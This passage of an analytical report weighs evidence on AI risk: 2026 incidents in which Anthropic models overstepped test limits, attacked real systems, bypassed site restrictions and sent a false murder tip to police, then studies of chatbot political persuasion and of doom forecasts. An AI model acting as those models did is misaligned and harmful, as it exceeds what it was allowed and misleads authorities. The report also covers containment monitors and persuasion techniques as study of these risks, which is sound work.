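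If so, AI alone has raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 times what it was. A company would get the same gain if AI did between a third and a half of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before. The comparison is approximate because METR measured the models rather than researchers' hours. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that obstacles outside the laboratory will hold it back.

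Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. People who look only at released models will also tend to underestimate the pace. Mowshowitz points out that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

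AI can do a large share of the work without making a share of the decisions. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it, and they can reject what Claude produces. But according to the company's October securities filing, the daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. Nobody can closely examine every line of 45 times as much code as they used to write, so engineers have to rely on automatic tests, other AI systems, or their sense of which changes are risky. Review can therefore become a formality even though engineers still have the authority to reject the code.

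Outside the AI industry the evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and they vary in how much people kept for themselves:

| Case | What the AI did | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code at Anthropic | Wrote over 90% of it in September 2026 | Engineers, with less and less time for each change |
| US report on a Chinese ship | Invented a cargo of nuclear parts | Officials, who noticed after planes had taken off |
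| Dutch welfare benefits | Flagged families for fraud | Officials who could have used their own judgement |
| Albanian government contracts | Was supposed to choose suppliers | In name an avatar, possibly officials behind it |
| Amazon warehouses | Directed staff and fired slow ones | Largely the software |

The most capable models in this table mostly work under some kind of review, while much simpler software has had more power over people's benefits and jobs. Employers and agencies seem to hand over decisions when doing so is cheap and the people affected can't easily object, without waiting for AI to become superhuman. This is closer to Sorota's fear of leaving things to machines than to a takeover. It also means AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how much authority it has.

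### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems took several actions that their developers had not authorized. These incidents are the closest thing to a test of whether people can keep control of AI. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

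In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four such incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records of model activity missed one incident from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

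Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except when they tried to abandon the task. They did not hide their actions or try to work with one another. However, when Anthropic edited a record in a follow-up experiment to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Being misled about the setting therefore explains only part of its behaviour.

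The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem in its tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. The safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's released models were switched off, so this rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour.

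The next disclosure involved more ordinary tasks. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and accessed data without payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

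One incident, on 18 July, attracted most of the attention. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, and said that technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

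Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains Claude. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. Microsoft's draft code requires the opposite. Persistence fits MIRI's earlier prediction that AI would become more tenacious as it got better at long tasks, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that models try too hard to finish tasks because developers reward them for finishing.

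Anthropic's disclosures show that a company can take months to discover what its systems have done, and people can't stop an action they haven't noticed. None of the disclosures describes a model that resisted being shut down. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

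### Why METR considered the risk low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

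The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication. Anthropic's decision not to soften an awkward verdict is mildly reassuring about the review, though not about the models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) similarly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the Claude Opus 4 models was low, partly because of their limited abilities. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

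By November Anthropic's position had shifted again. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

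An assurance of safety that depends on models' limited ability weakens as the models improve, and METR found them improving at twice the old rate. This is the strongest evidence here for the pessimists. There could be no disasters until the models become strong enough to cause one, so the absence of disaster so far doesn't establish that they are safe. But METR's verdict shows only that nobody has good enough evidence to rule out more capable models turning on people, not that they will.

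### Defective products or early warnings?

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, earned one of the first doctorates in artificial intelligence in 1979. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called the public debate "a real clown show" and the fear that AI will come alive, realize that it is being exploited and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". But he distinguishes chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite, from agents, which can act. His worries include cybersecurity and product liability. From that perspective, the false murder tip is a product fault, and the urgent questions are who pays for the damage and how to prevent another case.

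Joe Benton draws the opposite lesson in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He had left about two weeks before he explained his reasons in September, and was about to join METR. He points to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe. If companies keep up their pace and don't put more into safety, he expects much worse.

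MIRI's argument does not require a machine to feel resentment, so neither Kaplan's ridicule nor Pinker's point about alpha males weakens it. But the incidents fall well short of a takeover, which would require lasting concealment and aims beyond the task. Anthropic found neither in its September cases. It observed that each of those cases involved a single model, but that was not true of the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part.

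Product liability would be a sensible response whichever of them is right, because it gives companies a reason to find faults early. It works best when the harm is small enough that victims survive and can sue. Benton fears harm that no court could remedy, and a few cases of agents being caught are not enough evidence to tell whether that harm is coming.

### Where people restricted AI

Developers and governments keep imposing limits on AI that hold, which counts against the view that people have already lost control. After its incident, AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its work. The pause delayed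 research that the institute exists to carry out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company added a system that watches for models trying to leave a test environment, blocks the attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed recent tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside its own containment software, it found no case in which a model had broken out to reach outside systems it was supposed to avoid. It did find that staff had made mistakes in setting up the containment and that models had used some of them, although without compromising anything outside.

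These measures did not depend on the models agreeing to them, which is good evidence that people can still take back control of today's systems. It is weaker evidence about a much more capable model, which might notice the monitoring and change its behavior.

Pausing a test is also easier than giving up something people depend on. AISI could do without its riskiest experiments for a couple of months. A company that has stopped writing its own code, or an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers, would have to rebuild skills before it could do without AI. Kulveit and colleagues' fear that people will gradually lose power is mostly about this kind of dependence, which the restrictions of 2026 barely test. The fall of the Dutch government after the welfare scandal does offer some hope.

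### What would change minds

Kaplan, Narayanan and Kapoor should become more worried if a model took a forbidden action in ordinary use and hid it from the people monitoring it, particularly if copies of the model worked together to do so. A single case might be a fluke, but it would be harder to dismiss if developers retrained the model and its successor did the same thing and hid it better. It would be even more serious if a model resisted being taken out of service, because that would directly test whether people can take back control.

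Pessimists should worry less if Anthropic's changes to training eliminated persistence and it did not return over several more capable generations, including in settings the models could not recognize as tests. They should be even more reassured if METR found that a model could cause a catastrophe but still considered the risk low because of the model's safeguards or alignment. METR's assurance would then no longer weaken with each new release.

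The pace of research could change either side's view. If AI did more and more of the work at Anthropic but progress levelled off at about twice the old rate, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks. A rise well beyond three times the old rate would support the account in *AI 2027*, although it would not show what goals the resulting systems had.

People's dependence on AI is easier to test than an AI's motives. Organizations could start now by planting serious errors in AI-written work and counting how many their reviewers catch. They could also switch the AI off for a month to see whether staff can still do the job. If a hospital or a benefits office passed both tests, its managers would have good grounds for saying they were still in charge. Failure would mean they had lost some of their control to the AI, even though it had never tried to take it.

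## Evidence on AI's effect on elections and democratic institutions

### The alarm before 2024

Nearly half the world's people had a chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made generative AI widely available. Many politicians and commentators expected a disaster. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI-made fakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" (quoted in *The AI Election Panic*, Tech Policy Press). *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were also significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

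Some of the fakes people feared did appear. In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. In Slovakia in 2023, an audio fake of a candidate discussing vote rigging came out two days before the polls opened, when the law kept journalists from responding. *The Last Believable Election*, an essay that otherwise gives grave warnings about AI, describes both cases and concedes that neither swung its election. That is probably right about New Hampshire, but it is harder to be sure about Slovakia because nobody can observe how Slovaks would have voted without hearing the recording.

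Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London looked at more than 100 national elections held since the start of 2023 and identified AI interference in only 19, as Government Technology reported. They also found no clear sign that candidates had done much better or worse than expected from the polls. This comparison would reveal a fake that changed many minds in the last two days, but not a campaign that worked slowly over several months, because the polls would have moved along with the voters.

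Simon and Altay, who study news and misinformation, think the forecasts failed because they ignored decades of research on how hard it is to persuade voters. American campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle. Yet when the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, their best estimate was that adverts and contact with campaigns have no effect on whom people choose in a general election. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. If professional campaigns change so few votes, cheaper fakes should not change many more.

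New laws don't explain why the 2024 elections went better than expected. Twenty American states had rules against deceptive AI election content, including 15 that passed theirs that year, but Governing found no documented case of enforcement and little evidence that the rules deterred anyone.

The research on adverts leaves an important gap because adverts can't answer voters' questions. No campaign can afford a patient, well-informed canvasser for every voter, but a chatbot could in principle do that job.

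### How persuasive chatbots are

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* simultaneously published large experiments on whether AI can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36 and 42% of the original change.

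The best of eight strategies was to tell the model to provide a lot of information, and models that made more checkable claims persuaded more people. Giving the model personal information about each voter had a much smaller effect, adding less than half a point. This contradicts the popular theory that AI would manipulate voters by building a psychological profile of each one and exploiting it.

More of those claims were also false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would shift the views of people who disagreed with it by about 26 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims didn't seem to cause the persuasion, since a model told to make things up made more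 false claims without changing more minds. David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, thinks a model that has to keep producing claims eventually runs out of true ones.

People outside the richest companies can also produce this kind of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop, had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. With this method, the small model was as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A rule that applied only to the biggest developers would therefore miss many of the people who might want to misuse such a tool.

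In the *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, chatbots argued for one of the main candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of video adverts tested in earlier campaigns. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

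The largest change came in a smaller test, in which about 500 people talked to a chatbot about a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* quotes Rand describing the result for the presidential race as "not a huge effect". The obvious explanation for the difference is that Americans had much firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. If so, AI is a bigger danger in referendums and obscure local contests than in the elections people worry about most.

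In three of the countries studied, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although they were instructed to stick to facts. A voter who used such a chatbot to research both sides would get less accurate information about one side.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's persuasiveness with that of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent hours on paid research and could earn prizes of up to £1,000, but AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. After the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, it remained 4.1 points ahead.

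That lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as a person's. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver rather than special insight into the reader. That advantage might not carry over to doorstep conversations, where nobody can fit five times as many words into each reply.

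One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This result does not contradict the prediction as worded, because a small gift to charity is hardly against the giver's interests. But it makes it harder to believe the more general claim behind the prediction, that human persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

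The other study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured what people did after the conversation. Talking to an AI made British adults 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI could therefore affect an election by getting supporters to turn out, even if it changed nobody's mind. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and none of these experiments checked whether anyone voted.

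### From a paid conversation to the polls

All these participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which people rarely do unprompted. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 3,160 participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of this second group had a single openly persuasive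 conversation of the kind used in earlier studies.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views normally vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The hidden campaign's true effect could be anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

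The main obstacle was getting participants to encounter the argument. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI itself, yet only a third of participants had encountered the argument after five weeks. They then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% still never encountered it. The argument was also weak when it did appear, with a median of 54 words on the subject compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who encountered it more often were no more persuaded.

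Participants who used the altered chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it to a friend. A company that secretly promoted a candidate through its chatbot would probably have to choose between having a tiny effect and losing customers.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign gains 21 votes for every 100 people who talk to its chatbot, and a third of that gain lasts until polling day. If 2% of voters talk to the chatbot, the campaign gains about 0.14 percentage points (21 × 1/3 × 0.02). If half of all voters do, it gains 3.5 points, enough to decide many elections. These estimates are high because opinions on basic income are easier to change than opinions on a presidential candidate, and the other side can use chatbots too.

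In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that winning over a voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter to talk to it, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. They judged the danger small at the time because campaigns had no way to reach large numbers of voters through chatbots, but expected it to grow as more people used them.

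The field experiment is the best evidence so far against the fear, raised by Page, that a few companies could give every citizen's AI the same slant. But Velez and colleagues tested only a mild version, changing one instruction on one issue for two months. A company could train a slant into its model's answers on every subject and keep it there for years. Outsiders could detect such a slant by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers, which a university or newspaper could afford to do.

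### The 2026 midterms

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first US national elections in which campaigns routinely used AI. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. These figures come from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with reasons to make American elections look bad, but the researchers are American, and they think their total is too low because AI is hard to detect.

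One of the adverts showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Such adverts are ugly, and they deceive any viewer who takes them for real footage. But the total measures spending, not influence. If expensive adverts made by people barely change votes, there is little reason to expect AI-made ones to change more.

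Voters also used AI to learn about elections. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use it to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Groups on the left and right now study how chatbots describe candidates and which sources the chatbots use, and the left-wing group Run for Something recommends ways to change those descriptions.

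*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of chatbots that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, ran between February and August. The chatbots consistently rejected false claims, such as that voting machines were rigged, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves.

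Foreign governments used AI mainly to pose as someone else. In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories under their names, which small and medium-sized news outlets around the world published. OpenAI also banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know its purpose. According to The Record, some of the Russian operation's claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranians' social media comments drew little attention.

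These campaigns gained reach by using the existing audience of a trusted newspaper or institute. The pro-Kremlin websites that Schroeder and colleagues describe have hardly any readers, so the newer method looks more dangerous, though it also gave editors and officials a chance to stop it. How much else went undetected is unknown. The federal government and its partners in the states and industry might have noticed more, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that their cooperation had weakened before the vote.

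### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Democracy is in decline. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of scholars to rate countries' institutions, then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 that covers free elections, civil liberties, independent courts and limits on rulers. In their *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in autocracies. Democracy was weakening in 44 countries, up from 12 in 2005, and strengthening in only 18.

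When the decline began depends on how one averages the countries:

| World average | Highest score | Fall by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| Countries weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| Countries weighted by size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at least ten years after democracy peaked on each of these measures, so generative AI cannot have started the decline. Two of the three peaks also came before Facebook existed, which is evidence against blaming older software, such as the algorithms that choose what people see on social media.

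AI could still have worsened a democratic decline that began before it, and the sharpest fall in the United States came in 2025, when AI was spreading quickly. But Nord and colleagues attribute that fall to President Trump's concentration of power in the presidency. Their measure of how well Congress limits the president lost a third of its value in one year and reached its lowest point in over a century, while the scores for elections stayed stable. If AI-made falsehoods were the main cause, one would expect trouble in elections first. A president can also override Congress without using AI.

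AI could have weakened democracy indirectly by helping to elect leaders who then undermined it. The experiments make a large effect unlikely in 2024, when few voters discussed politics with chatbots, but they can't rule out a small one in a close race. Country-level data are even less informative, because chatbots became available almost everywhere at about the same time, leaving few countries without them for comparison. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that organizations are building generative AI into already complicated processes, which makes it hard to attribute changes in the results to AI.

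Simon and Altay make the distraction argument about democracy. They worry that concern about AI draws attention away from more serious threats, including laws that stop people voting, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists. V-Dem's figures support their ranking of the threats. Of the 44 countries where democracy is declining, 32 have governments that censor the media and 30 have governments that repress civic groups. Governments were doing both long before they had AI.

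### Slower effects

Elections are the easiest part of democracy to study because they have dates and results. Several fears about AI concern changes that would take years, and there is little evidence about those changes.

AI's best-documented effect on elections is on trust. In 2024 a claim spread online that photographs of crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures. The Atlantic Council (2024) connects the case to the "liar's dividend", the advantage a public figure gains when people are so used to fakes that they dismiss real evidence. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but doubt too much of the true news. Warning people about fakes could therefore do harm as well as good. The Brennan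 Center's tests showed that voters who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real often won't get a reliable answer.

Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations in September found that people asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01% of them, or roughly 25. This is mildly reassuring about Sorota's fear that citizens will let machines decide for them. But people who see an AI summary above their search results haven't asked for advice, and they may accept the summary without thinking of that as a decision. Sorota worried mainly about officials deferring to AI, and the evidence for that is still a handful of scandals like the Dutch one.

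V-Dem's count of governments that repress civic groups doesn't show how many used AI surveillance or whether it made their repression more effective. AI surveillance may add a great deal for a government that could never afford informers but little for one that already has informers and compliant courts.

The argument about wealth has some indirect support. Political scientists have found that democratic backsliding is more likely where inequality is rising, and the loss of American factory jobs to China in the early 2000s contributed to lasting anger at the political establishment. If AI replaces workers on a similar scale, it could weaken democracy even without fake videos. The outcome would depend on how governments share out the gains, and it is too early to see AI's effect in data on inequality. Money from AI is already reaching politics directly through groups such as Leading the Future,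 although nobody has shown that it decided an election.

### What data would settle it

Researchers have measured persuasion by chatbots fairly well. They have hardly measured most of the other dangers:

| Feared mechanism | Best measurement so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that argue for one side | Large effects in paid conversations, very small ones in ordinary use | A field experiment during a real campaign, with turnout checked against public records |
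| AI accounts posing as citizens | Campaigns that companies happened to catch | Platforms' records of how many people saw and answered such accounts |
| Distrust of real evidence | Individual cases and one-off tests | The same test of true and false news, repeated every year |
| Officials deferring to software | Scandals that came to light | How often officials overrule it, and how often they should have |
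| Loss of skill in courts and newsrooms | Workers' own reports about their thinking | Tests of trainees with and without AI over several years |
| Surveillance | Repression in general | Records of what police bought, matched with arrests of protesters |
| A coup with automated forces | None, since no such army exists | Audits of who can command military AI and whether it has secret loyalties |

The most urgent gap in the research is the effect of swarms of AI accounts posing as citizens. The technology exists, and studies of openly artificial chatbots provide little evidence about accounts that people mistake for a neighbour's. Platforms could study this now. Before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers removed political adverts from some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks and found no effect on turnout, polarization or whether people thought the election was legitimate.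 A platform could similarly remove suspected AI accounts from the feeds of a random group of users, then compare their trust and opinions with everyone else's. Regulators will probably need to require such a study, because the platform would have to disclose how many suspected AI accounts it has.

Officials' deference to AI could be tested even sooner. A benefits agency that introduces AI in some offices a year before others could compare the two groups. It could also plant errors in the software's output, as any organization can do to check its reviewers, and count how many the staff catch. Counting how often staff overrule the software would not be enough, because a low number could mean either that they have stopped checking its work or that it is usually right.

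## How doom forecasts are made and how well they have done

A P(doom) figure is someone's judgement expressed as a number, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate it from. Christiano's two figures were for different events, and when two people compare their figures, they are often estimating different events too.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but people could eventually recover, and existential if they could never recover. Existential risks include extinction, but also a future in which AI permanently rules over people who are alive and comfortable. Someone who expects that future should assign a high probability to existential catastrophe but a low one to mass death.

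Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of doom at 50% if someone builds superintelligence. A person who accepted that estimate but thought there was only a one-in-five chance of anyone building it would report 10%. Hinton has given both a figure of over 50%, based on his own reading of the evidence, and one of 10 to 20%, which allows for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

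Figures also change as people repeat them. Hubinger gave more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline six years earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but made the same mistake a few lines later. For a 10% risk, the shorter deadline raises the annual risk from about 1% to about 2.6%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), an announcement by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, changed Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" to a 25% chance of human extinction.

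### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then working on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to derive a figure step by step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) covers only catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems take power against people's wishes. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking, science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has happened.

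| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
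| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about the third step. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems, and thought deceiving the testers was a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for. On the fourth step, he expected plenty of smaller accidents to warn people in time, but doubted that every company and country would respond.

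Small changes to these probabilities change the result a lot. A reader in late 2026 might raise the first to 95%, because AI has advanced so fast, and the third to 70%, because Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. The result would then rise to 13%. Halving Carlsmith's original third and fifth probabilities instead would lower it to 1.3%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022, a year after first releasing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

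According to the Alignment Newsletter, alignment researcher Rohin Shah filled in the six steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to 4%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shah had commented on earlier drafts. Carlsmith also warned that the people he discussed the subject with were mostly friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

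The method can also make the estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion seems. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. Carlsmith tried to check for this with a three-step version, which also came to about 5%, though by then he was used to his original numbers. AI could also cause a catastrophe even if some of the six steps are false, so he thought the total should be a percentage point or two higher.

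Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects that a single average hides how lopsided the possibilities are, and uses wide ranges for the inputs to arrive at 1.6%. Suppose, in a simpler case, that there are two steps and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Multiplying them gives 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the danger is below 10% in three cases out of four. But the average is 25%, and people who can't tell which case they are in should prepare for the average. The calculation is therefore a good reason to learn more about the uncertain steps, but not to worry less.

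### What surveys and tournaments found

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ran the largest survey of its kind at the time. In the autumn of 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They gave different groups three versions of the question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

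| What might cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the group's answers were inconsistent but no individual's were. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures.

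Wording also affected the dates. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 17 years away when they asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked the question. Seeing examples of unlikely events first lowered the estimates a lot.

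Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and nobody knows whether the rest were more or less worried. Results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a discussion at Harvard, asked a nearly identical question before the event began, gave a median answer of between 40 and 60%. People who attend a discussion about extinction are hardly typical, but researchers aren't necessarily well informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety.

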